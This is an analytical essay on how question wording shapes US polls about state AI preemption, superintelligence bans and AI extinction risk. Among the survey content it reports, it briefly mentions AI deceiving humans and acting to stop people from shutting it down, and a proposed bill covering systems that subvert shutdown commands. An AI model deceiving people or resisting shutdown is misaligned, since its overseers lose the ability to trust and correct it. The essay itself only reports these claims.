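In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), Morning Consult put the same choice to 1,978 registered voters from 22 to 24 November. Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 75% between the first and second time respondents were asked. This time they answered twelve questions in between instead of nine, but the extra arguments about national security added no further support.

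The survey included a small wording experiment. Morning Consult asked roughly half the sample whether they agreed that "individual states" should not be able to control AI development for the rest of the country, and 64% did. It asked the other half about "large states like California or Texas" instead, and 60% agreed. The drop in agreement could be chance, but disagreement rose from 17% to 23%, which is more than chance would normally produce in groups of about 1,000. If TechNet hoped that naming California would increase opposition to state laws, the results show no such effect.

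The press release from TechNet (2025) claimed more than the poll questions could support. Its subheading said that Americans preferred Congress, "not individual states", to lead on AI policy. The question offered only Congress, the president or someone else, so respondents could not pick the states. Congress got 49%, and the 32-point lead that TechNet advertised was over the president. The release also said that 68% thought state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but respondents had agreed that these authorities should not set *national* security standards, which is hardly a controversial view.

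The Institute for Family Studies changed its question to mention the defense bill, asking about Congress "adding a provision to a military spending bill" that would block states from regulating AI. It found 57% opposed, 19% in favor and 24% unsure. Trump voters opposed the provision by 43% to 25%.

Mentioning a military bill could push answers either way, because some people dislike seeing unrelated measures added to a defense bill and others will support nearly anything they associate with the armed forces. Support and opposition were both within two points of June's results, so the mention probably made little difference, though the Institute for Family Studies would have needed to ask half the sample without it to be sure. The institute's press release, *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), gives neither the dates nor the number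 of voters and describes the methodology as "available upon request". A later institute brief gives the full sample as 1,000.

Demand Progress commissioned a Tavern Research poll that asked likely voters to choose between a single national standard that states could not add to and a minimum federal standard that they could. The other two sponsors had avoided this question. The poll ran on 24 and 25 November, as TechNet's was finishing. Demand Progress reported that 53% chose the minimum standard and 34% the single national standard, with 13% unsure. In the table, the share favoring the national or preemptive answer comes first.

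| November 2025 poll | Choice | All voters | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, second asking | One national policy, or 50 state policies | 75–25 | 76% national |
| Institute for Family Studies | Support or oppose a provision blocking states | 19–57 | 25–43 (Trump voters) |
| Demand Progress | Bar state AI laws, or let states make them | 35–52 | 41–47 |
| Demand Progress | One standard with no state additions, or a federal minimum with state additions | 34–53 | 46–38 |

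TechNet's national policy had about twice the support of Demand Progress's national standard, a gap of 40 points. The comparison isn't perfect, because Tavern let people say they were unsure and interviewed a somewhat different group of voters. But the largest difference between the questions is that Tavern spelled out what the states would lose, and I can't find another difference that would plausibly explain the gap.

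The wording changed which side was ahead among Republicans. They narrowly favored letting states make their own laws when asked the plain question, but narrowly favored a single standard when Tavern offered one, so a Republican senator could cite polling from that November to support either vote. Party labels may also have affected their answers, because between the two questions Tavern had described preemption several times as something Republicans wanted and Democrats were trying to stop.

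Tavern also tested whether promising federal rules would reduce opposition. It told respondents that some people thought blocking state laws would make sense alongside a federal standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies. Only 31% agreed, and 56% said states should still be able to go further. About a third of the sample had quit the survey by this point, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

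### The same pollster with a different sponsor

Morning Consult's next poll on the subject makes it hard to attribute the result to the firm. From 17 to 19 December, less than four weeks after TechNet's survey, the firm interviewed 1,800 registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). It found that 57% thought states should be able to pass AI laws "so they can address local needs and concerns", 24% wanted states barred from passing them "so that companies don't face a patchwork of regulations", and 18% weren't sure.

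The industry's favorite word for state laws was "patchwork". TechNet used it in its summaries, though its questions said "fragmented", "fractured" and "conflicting". In this poll, Morning Consult used the word in the question, as the reason for prohibiting state laws, and still found less than a quarter of voters in favor. The word seems much less persuasive when respondents can see that the alternative is a prohibition on state laws.

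The Tech Oversight Project's poll gave a reason for each side, so it handled this better than either June poll, but its introduction was worse. It wrongly said that Trump had signed an order that "restricts states from enacting their own laws" on AI. The order directed federal officials to sue states and withhold some of their broadband money, but it could not stop a legislature from passing a law. Naming Trump also invited respondents to answer according to their opinion of him.

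On the same December dates, the Tech Oversight Project had YouGov ask 1,016 registered voters about data centers, this time using most of TechNet's techniques. Respondents first read that data centers raise energy bills, cause pollution and use billions in taxpayer funding without creating many jobs. They then said whether they supported a law forcing "Big Tech, not taxpayers" to pay the true cost, with no option to say they weren't sure. In the group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025), 85% supported the law and 14% did not.

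The Institute for Family Studies tried to word its questions neutrally in a January 2026 survey of almost 6,200 people, which a different company carried out. A few respondents complained that the questions favored the AI industry. The institute reported that 62% of voters wanted states to be free to regulate how businesses and households use AI, so the majority for state authority doesn't depend on the word "block". But when the institute asked whether a candidate's support for limiting state AI laws would affect their vote, Republicans nationally were close to neutral.

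### Direct questions and agree/disagree statements

The Echelon Insights poll for Common Sense Media, from the week the House passed the moratorium, shows how much the form of a question can affect answers within one survey. When asked directly about putting the provision in the budget bill, 59% of respondents opposed it and 25% supported it. When read a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", 81% agreed and 11% disagreed.

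The two figures can't both measure opposition to the moratorium. When asked directly, 59% of voters opposed it, but 81% agreed with the statement, so more than half of the 41% who had not opposed the moratorium must have agreed with the statement. Since 25% of voters supported the moratorium and only 19% did not agree with the statement, at least 6% of all voters favored the moratorium and also agreed with an argument against it.

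Part of the difference is acquiescence bias, the tendency "to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests for the same bias in chatbots, takes this definition from the survey researcher Jon Krosnick, along with an estimate that the effect is about 10%. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists effort, distraction and lack of interest among the possible causes. All three are likely when a pollster asks about a clause in a budget bill that most people have never heard of.

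Polls on other topics have the same problem. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* argues that researchers overestimate belief in conspiracies by asking whether people agree, for example, that global elites planned the 9/11 attacks. A common remedy is to offer answers that name the thing being measured, such as "support" and "oppose", as Echelon did in its direct question. Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, compare such questions with agree/disagree ones and note that the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, had recently adopted this remedy.

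If acquiescence added ten points to the 81%, the figure without it would be 71%, still well above 59%. The content of the statement probably explains much of the remaining gap. It makes three claims at once, and almost everyone believes two of them, that AI is exciting and that it brings risks. "Sit on the sidelines" also sounds feeble, unlike "not regulate AI", and the pollsters gave respondents no counterargument.

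Both camps got majorities to agree with such statements. In Echelon's poll, 77% agreed that states have a right to make laws about technology and that Congress shouldn't take it away. Two weeks later, 63% of TechNet's respondents agreed that individual states should not be able to control AI development for the rest of the country. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 40% of voters would agree with both. Sponsors used the two statements to support opposite policies, though the statements don't strictly contradict each other.

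Echelon's most useful finding was that 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. This explains how TechNet and the Institute for Family Studies could both find majorities, and it fits the 53% who later chose a federal minimum with room for state laws. It was also awkward for anyone who wanted to present the public as simply for Washington or for the states. Common Sense Media's release listed the 81% first, the 73% second, and the 59% who opposed the actual provision last. A staff member with time for one number would probably have taken away the 81%, which was the least informative of the three.

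### How to read a question about state AI laws

Langer Research, a polling firm, sums up the problem of question wording as "you get what you ask". The following checks take a few minutes if the sponsor has published its toplines. If it hasn't, it's worth requesting them before repeating the number.

1. Read the full question and every answer on offer, and ignore the sponsor's summary until afterwards. TechNet's subheading about "individual states" fails at this step.
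2. Work out what each answer would take away, and from whom. If an option promises a national policy without mentioning state laws, don't count the people who chose it as supporters of preemption.
3. Look for "not sure" and "both". If either is missing, find a question in the same survey, or in another from about the same time, that includes it.
4. Read the questions that came earlier. If the pollster asked the same thing twice, use the first result.
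5. Prefer a direct question to an agree/disagree statement. For the moratorium, that means quoting Echelon's 59% and leaving the 81% alone.
6. Compare the question with the bill as it stood on the day of the interviews, including whether it contained any federal rules. Be wary of verbs that settle the matter in advance. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project reported that 71% of voters in Lori Trahan's district opposed efforts to "weaken" Massachusetts chatbot laws, and few people will say they want a weaker protection.
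7. Before deciding that two polls conflict, add the two majorities and subtract 100. If the answer is above zero, at least that share of voters holds both views, and it is worth asking what they want.

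## Wording questions about superintelligence

Many voters have never thought about superintelligence. In a survey by Public First, a policy research firm, 44% of Americans did not know that leading AI labs were trying to build it, and 23% thought that trying was a good idea. Pollsters therefore have to explain the subject before asking about it, and respondents who have just heard of superintelligence for the first time will rely heavily on that explanation.

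Leaving out the explanation causes a different problem. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to digital minds, asked Americans when various kinds of AI would arrive. It gave no definitions because it wanted to learn what people already took the terms to mean. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports median answers of two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Many researchers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing, so the three-year gap suggests that respondents were guessing from the words.

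### What the Future of Life Institute's respondents read

The Future of Life Institute explained superintelligence at length in the poll it published with its October 2025 call for a prohibition. Its pollster, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel from 29 September to 5 October. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a margin of error of 2.2 points, which assumes a simple random sample and makes no allowance for weighting.

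Respondents read two definitions. The first defined "expert-level AI" as systems that work toward complicated goals on their own and match skilled professionals at many kinds of work. It included seven examples, among them running a research project without human guidance, treating patients as well as a specialist and carrying out a company's strategy over several years.

The second description was of "superhuman AI", systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Its six examples included inventing new technologies, solving old problems in mathematics and philosophy, designing better AI systems, and planning well enough to "outmaneuver human organizations", for instance in a military campaign. Respondents also read that many AI researchers expected superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI quickly, perhaps within weeks. Each description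 ended with a statement that there was controversy, with one clause giving supporters' views and one giving critics' views.

Some of this wording is alarming, particularly the military example and the mention of weeks. But few respondents thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even though they had just read that many researchers did.

Respondents also rated 13 possible benefits and 12 possible risks as reasons for or against developing the two technologies. For superhuman AI, the most popular benefit, solving all major scientific challenges, scored 67%, and the most widely accepted risks scored 66%. This format was much fairer than TechNet's list of arguments for a national policy. The order of the pollster's report suggests that respondents answered these items before the main question. If so, they had already spent longer thinking about superhuman AI than most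 voters ever will. The results are a reasonable estimate of what Americans would think after a short briefing, but they are a poor prediction of what a member of Congress will hear at a town hall.

### What they answered

The main question was how each technology should be developed. Bryson Gillette sorted respondents by their answers into those who were "not bought in" to development under current conditions, "ambiguous" or "bought in". Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives figures for some of the individual answers, and readers can calculate the others by subtraction.

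| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| Remainder, presumably not sure | about 4% | about 4% |

The first two rows add up to the institute's headline figures of 57% for expert-level AI and 64% for superhuman AI. The pollster's executive summary says "just under 1-in-10" were bought in to expert-level AI, but its tables show 17%, so "1-in-10" is probably a mistake for "1-in-5".

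The same people answered about both technologies, so their answers give some idea of how much a definition can matter. The share saying "never" was 17% for an AI as good as an expert and 30% for one better than anybody. The combined share for "never" and "only after confirming" rose by only seven points, because fewer people chose "only after confirming".

Most of the 64% who objected to developing superintelligence under current conditions also objected to expert-level AI. Bryson Gillette reports that 18% of them, or about 12% of all adults (0.18 × 64), were ambivalent about expert-level AI or supported it. Around half of all adults therefore objected to developing both. An advocate can fairly cite the 64% as evidence that people want AI companies to slow down, but it is weaker evidence that they share the institute's view of where the danger starts.

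The institute also reported that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed it. These figures came from a different set of questions, in which respondents rated several approaches one at a time and could support more than one. An "immediate pause" until safety is proven got 64% support, which happens to match the figure for the main question on superhuman AI. At least 37% (73 + 64 − 100) must have supported both a pause and slow development.

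About as many people wanted AI regulated "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before release, and the institute put that comparison under its headline. It did not mention that regulating AI like software came third, ahead of the pause. Since the United States regulates most software lightly, the popularity of both comparisons suggests that many respondents approved of any option that mentioned regulation.

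According to the institute, people who knew more about AI demanded tighter safeguards. Bryson Gillette measured knowledge with a 16-item quiz on what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. But two of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive humans and can act to stop people from shutting it down. Believing those things is a reason to worry, so the quiz partly measures the worry it is supposed to explain. By contrast, 46% of people who rated their *own* knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development.

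### The "95%" claim

In the press release for the October statement, which Hardin quotes, institute president Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted as opponents everyone except the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

The other 95% included 64% who said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is safe, 16% whom the pollster called ambiguous, about 4% who gave no position, and about 11% who wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes. The last group is the main problem for the claim, because companies following normal business processes compete to build a product first, and Tegmark calls this competition a race. Without that group and the people with no position, the figure falls to 80%, and removing the ambiguous group as well lowers it to 64%.

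The institute made a related mistake when it described the 5% as the share who supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". The status quo in October 2025 was closer to normal business processes than to development at any speed, so 16% would have been a fairer figure.

Another result from the survey shows how fragile the 5% is. When respondents rated approaches one at a time, 39% of those with low quiz scores supported unrestricted development. Low scorers made up 15% of adults, so these supporters alone were about 6% of the population (0.15 × 39%), without counting the 52% of AI workers and others who agreed. Some of these respondents probably endorsed contradictory approaches, but an opponent could use the figure just as Tegmark used his.

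The wording also differs slightly between the survey and the release. Bryson Gillette describes the conditional answer as developing superhuman AI only after confirming that it could be controlled and made safe. The release says respondents wanted to wait for "scientific agreement" on this, which is closer to the text of the October statement. The survey found that people preferred scientific organizations to AI companies as decision makers, but the conditional answer did not specify who would confirm safety and control.

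*Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, a Fortune news story (Nolan, 2025), printed the 95% quotation alongside the 64% and 5% figures but left out the other answers readers would need to check it. It also described the 64% as people who wanted proof of safety first, although nearly half of them had said never. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* correctly split the 64% into the 30% who said never and the 34% who wanted proof of safety first, and disclosed that the institute was a donor to its publisher.

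Tegmark could have made a strong case without exaggerating. The survey found that 64% of adults think superhuman AI should not be built until it is safe, or should never be built, while 16% would let companies go ahead. That is a four-to-one margin, and a skeptical staff member who looked it up would find that it was true.

### Whether this was the first such survey

The Future of Life Institute wrote that, to its knowledge, this was "the first public large-scale survey" specifically about attitudes to developing AGI and superintelligence. The Sentience Institute had already asked about both in a 2023 supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It found that 63% of Americans supported banning the development of AGI "smarter than humans", 64% supported a global ban on data centers large enough to train such systems, and 69% supported a six-month pause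 on AI development.

The AIMS survey also asked about other subjects, such as whether people would grant AIs any moral protection, so the Future of Life Institute could argue that its own survey was the first devoted to advanced AI. The size of its survey doesn't help that argument much, because the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, as many as Bryson Gillette did. It asked whether they supported developing "high-level machine intelligence", defined roughly as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of 45 surveys, gives the result as 31% in favor and 27% against.

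Two months before the institute's poll, the survey firm Verasight told 1,509 adults that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% were in favor, 16% were opposed and 17% weren't sure. The institute's survey was more detailed than these polls, and its "never" answer was particularly useful, but it wasn't the first large survey about such systems.

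The earlier surveys are a useful check on the result. The AIMS figure of 63% and the institute's 64% came from different organizations, which asked different questions in different years. One survey gave respondents a single phrase, and the other gave them two long definitions and 25 arguments. Because the figures are so close despite these differences, it is unlikely that Bryson Gillette's descriptions created the majority.

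The AIMS survey is another reason to interpret such a majority cautiously. More people supported a ban on robot-human hybrids (72%) and on AI-enhanced humans (71%) than on AGI smarter than humans. Many people will probably support a ban on any technology that sounds strange and that they don't expect to miss, although Americans may have thought carefully about hybrids and consider them the greater threat.

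The Sentience Institute also tested whether asking about support or opposition changed the results. When asked whether they supported government regulation that slows AI development, 71% of people said yes, which means at most 29% opposed it. But 37% said they opposed such regulation when the question asked about opposition instead. The wording therefore shifted the result by at least eight points, even though a clear majority held both times.

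The figures from 2018 and 2025 are not reliable evidence of a trend, because the survey questions differed. Opinion may well have hardened after ChatGPT came out in between, but the 2018 question was about support for a technology, with 42% of respondents taking neither side, while the AIMS question was about support for a ban. People who tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes would count as supporters of the technology in the first survey and of the ban in the second.

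### Asking about extinction

Results on extinction vary even more. The Future of Life Institute's summary cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% of adults were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. In August, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16%, after nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%).

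These results are compatible because the March question asked whether people were concerned, while the August question asked them to compare dangers. Someone can be concerned about something they think improbable, and someone who fears AI may still think nuclear war more likely.

The limit of three picks probably lowered AI's share only slightly. The shares for all the listed causes and "other" add up to 208%, and 90% of respondents named something, so those who did averaged about 2.3 picks. At that average, at least three in ten of them must have left a pick unused. Any of these who hadn't chosen AI could have added it without dropping another cause.

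The limit on picks may have affected the comparison between parties more. AI was the choice of 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats, but 56% of Democrats used a pick on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. With 406 Democrats and 286 Republicans in the sample, the six-point gap on AI could also be due to chance.

The institute asked about extinction in a third way in its own survey. Of the Americans surveyed, 66% considered "potential extinction of humanity" a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% considered it a bad one. Some of that 23% probably thought extinction too unlikely to count, rather than being indifferent to it, and others may have been confused by an answer scale on which they had to call something a "bad reason not to develop" AI.

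The institute correctly reported that extinction and loss of control were among the top reasons against developing superhuman AI, but all six risks scored between 61% and 66%. Scores that close mostly show that people who disliked superhuman AI accepted whatever reasons the poll offered.

In 2025, an advocate could therefore cite a real poll to say that two-thirds, over a third, or a sixth of Americans worried about extinction from AI. The August figure is the most relevant to a congressional office that wants to know whether voters will raise the subject themselves. By September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave a higher figure than either YouGov poll. Worry may have risen, but the fear that something *could* happen is also the easiest version to agree with.

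### Objections to the prohibition

Critics of the October statement mostly attacked the proposal rather than the poll. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had worked in the Trump White House, and others complained that the statement did not explain how to carry out a moratorium, which they said would be very difficult. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, which summarized the dispute, the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus is useful because it motivates people to work out the specific policies.

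Ball's objection also applies to the poll. The 34% who wanted confirmation of safety first were not told who would confirm it, what test the AI would have to pass, or how the United States would stop a company in another country. Some might have changed their minds if told that a world body with power to inspect data centers would confirm safety, and others if told that the AI companies would. The poll did mention competition with other countries, but as one benefit in a list, and 59% called it a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

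Alexander's reply also works better for the poll than it might seem, because voters routinely tell pollsters what they want without knowing how to get it. A respondent can want cheaper medicine, for example, without knowing how to draft the bill. Congress can reasonably take the 64% as evidence that voters think a problem deserves its attention, but not that they would accept any particular method of enforcement.

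The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense". He described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers say might cause extinction. His description fits the 34% who chose the conditional answer, but not the 30% who said never. A campaign that quotes the two groups together should decide which policy it is asking for, because a member of Congress can agree to safety requirements without agreeing to a permanent ban.

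The White House disagreed with the premise. Transformer noted that Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, had recently dismissed the idea that AI poses an existential risk. A public poll can't settle that disagreement, because respondents who have just read a definition of superhuman AI don't know whether anyone can control it.

### Later polls and the Sanders–Casar bill

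On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, partnered with him in the House. Six days later Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. It found 68% in favor and 25% opposed, with 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans in support. The account in Common Dreams mentions no outside sponsor and paraphrases the question as whether voters would support temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligent programs.

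That question combined the pause and the ban, so a voter who wanted only one had to accept or reject both. The result is relevant to a vote on the bill, since members would also have to vote on both together, but it doesn't show that 68% want a permanent ban.

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, only 30% of adults said superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% would have allowed it once someone had confirmed it was safe. If a pollster removes the conditional answer, most of that second group will probably choose the ban, which could bring support close to the 68% in the other survey. The two surveys covered different populations a year apart, so opinion may also have changed. But it would be risky to tell a senator that support for a permanent ban had more than doubled.

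The poll also came out two weeks before the bill, which the sponsors presented on 23 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). Descriptions of what the bill would ban differ. Common Dreams' story on the poll described programs that surpass human cognition *and* resist attempts to shut them down. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders lists systems that surpass human intelligence, *or* could overthrow governments, *or* have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The second version is much broader because it could include a system that ignores a shutdown command but isn't smarter than people. A voter could easily support the first version and be unsure about the second.

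At the end of that month, Bryson Gillette again asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, using a much shorter definition than in 2025. The new definition was AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The question was about companies, so some of the 58% might accept superintelligence built by a government laboratory or an international project.

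| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for the Governance of AI, June 2018 | Developing machines better than a typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks | 31% for, 27% against |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Banning AGI smarter than humans | 63% for |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | 67% for, 16% against |
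| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | How to develop superhuman AI, after a long description | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% against |

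News organizations without a stake in the bill asked about speed instead. In October 2026, 64% of Americans told the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published five days before Sanders and Casar presented their bill, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Even so, Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

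A sponsor could measure voters' support for the permanent ban itself by asking a random half of the sample about it and the other half about the pause. Both questions should offer the answer "not until it is shown to be safe", since that was the most popular answer in 2025.

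## Checking sponsored results against independent surveys and counterarguments

A sponsored poll that finds majority support for a bill is more believable if organizations with no stake in the bill find it too, and if that support survives once voters have heard the other side. A member of Congress will also want to know whether those voters care enough to act on their answers. In 2025, independent surveys generally found majority support for regulating AI as well, and that support held up fairly well against counterarguments. The evidence that voters would act on it was much weaker.

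### Surveys with no stake in the bill

Several independent organizations asked about AI rules around the time of the moratorium, and some used better samples than most sponsors did. The Pew Research Center recruits its panel by picking home addresses at random, so people can't sign themselves up. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of Pew's August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), live interviewers called random phone numbers in early April 2025 and reached 1,562 adults. The University of Massachusetts Amherst ran a poll the same month.

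Gallup's survey ran from 25 April to 5 May, ending about a week before the moratorium became public. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, names the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) as Gallup's partner. SCSP works to keep the United States competitive in AI, so if it wanted a particular answer, it probably wanted one favoring faster AI development. Fox News polled registered voters in December, as preemption moved from the defense bill to an executive order.

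| Survey | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | Which worries you more: government going too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | About 60% not far enough |
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | Is government doing enough to regulate AI? | 69% not enough, 15% enough |
| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | Should government strictly regulate AI? | 58% agree, 17% disagree, 24% neither |
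| Gallup, April–May 2025 | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |

AIPI's first poll of 2025 is in line with these results. In it, 73% supported mandatory safety measures and 7% supported no regulation, close to Gallup's 80% and 9%. The Institute for Family Studies found 90% support for child-protection guardrails, higher than any figure in the table, as expected given the question's wording.

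Support was highest when pollsters set safety against speed. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports a third example, the 2025 Axios Harris poll, in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower. Choosing caution has no obvious downside for a respondent, whereas some people associate "regulation" with things they dislike about government. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that only 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored regulation when Vanderbilt University asked about it in March 2026. An advocate can safely say that around six or seven in ten Americans want more regulation and that about eight in ten prefer caution to speed, but not that eight in ten want regulation.

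Independent pollsters also write imperfect questions. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules on AI safety, although Congress had passed few, and didn't ask which rules people had in mind. Vigers and Lall also report that 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules. But only 54% said the government should write rules for the companies, so at least 43% accepted rules without choosing the government to write them. Some of the 54% were also among the 53% who wanted companies to write shared rules.

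None of the five surveys included a question about preemption. Fox came closest by asking who should oversee AI. Balara reports that 28% chose the technology industry, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Support for the states was similar in TechNet's November poll, in which 25% preferred 50 state policies and 75% a national policy. But Congress and the president together got only 35% in the Fox survey, so much of TechNet's majority may have come from people who would have chosen the industry or no regulation if the poll had offered those options. The Fox result is also awkward for safety groups, because it suggests that many people who want AI developed carefully would leave oversight to the companies.

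Trust in the federal government complicates polling on federal AI rules. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey from August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, in which 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. After Trump took office, the parties switched places. The Next Web (2026) cites a later Pew survey in which 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. Little about AI explains this reversal. A poll on "federal" regulation partly measures what people think of the current president, so a party split found under one administration may not hold under the next.

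There is some contrary evidence from Public First (2025), which found less enthusiasm than before for introducing specific AI policies now and more people calling the options simply bad ideas. But on Quinnipiac's broader question, the share who said government was doing too little rose to 74% in a later survey, according to RetailWire's *Majority of Americans Believe Businesses, Gov't Aren't Doing Enough on AI Standards*. People can want more done about AI while disliking each proposal they read. Public First's result is more worrying for a campaign trying to pass a specific bill.

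### Letting voters hear the other side

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to measure what people would think after a fair debate, while most polls measure what they think after reading a sentence or two. It surveyed 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025, a few weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium.

The survey took about 20 minutes. Respondents first read a briefing on what AI can do and what worries people about it. For most proposals, they then read arguments for and against and rated how convincing each one was. They also rated how acceptable the proposal was, from 0 to 10, and finally said whether they favored or opposed it. Experts from both sides had reviewed the text to make sure it was accurate and used the strongest arguments available. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prints the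 whole questionnaire, so readers can judge the text for themselves.

| Proposal | Found arguments for it convincing | Found arguments against it convincing | In favor | Rep. | Dem. | Ind. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-required tests before companies release AI that makes major decisions about people | 77–84% | 59–69% | 79% | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | No separate arguments | No separate arguments | 78% | 82% | 78% | 65% |
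| Telling the government, on request, how a company trained its AI | 78–80% | 59–66% | 74% | 77% | 76% | 61% |
| Labels on deepfakes shown in public | 83–84% | 53–57% | 80% | 83% | 81% | 65% |
| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 82% | 53–56% | 80% | 83% | 78% | 75% |
| A treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 74–81% | 60–64% | 74% | 75% | 77% | 63% |

The most persuasive argument against testing was that federal bureaucrats would slip their own bias into the tests, which 69% of respondents found convincing. Since 84% found it convincing that companies cut corners on safety, at least 53% (84 + 69 − 100) found both arguments convincing. Yet 79% ended up in favor of testing, so it would be hard to argue that they supported regulation only because nobody had told them about its drawbacks.

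The results were also stable. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares them with a March 2024 survey and finds changes of four points or less on the five domestic proposals. Only support for the weapons treaty changed much, falling from 81% to 74%.

The headline figures are probably a little high, because almost nobody registered as undecided. The 0-to-10 ratings give a stricter measure. For the testing proposal, 70% gave a score above 5, the point labeled "just tolerable" in the survey. At least nine points of the 79% therefore came from people who found the proposal tolerable at best. By the same measure, support for the six proposals ranged from 65% to 74%, still a clear majority for each.

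Independents were noticeably less supportive than Republicans or Democrats. They were also more likely to say they had read or heard little or nothing about recent AI developments (46%, compared with 27% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats). In the quarter of the sample from the most Republican states, 74% favored testing, compared with 85% in the quarter from the most Democratic states.

The program did not ask for opinions before showing the arguments, so its survey can't show how many people changed their minds. It also did not ask about preemption or superintelligence. Respondents read in the briefing that some experts fear highly autonomous AI could escape human control, and that such long-term concerns would come up again later, but the only later proposal that came close was the weapons treaty. The 2024 survey went further by asking about an international agency to regulate large-scale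 AI projects, which voters favored, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

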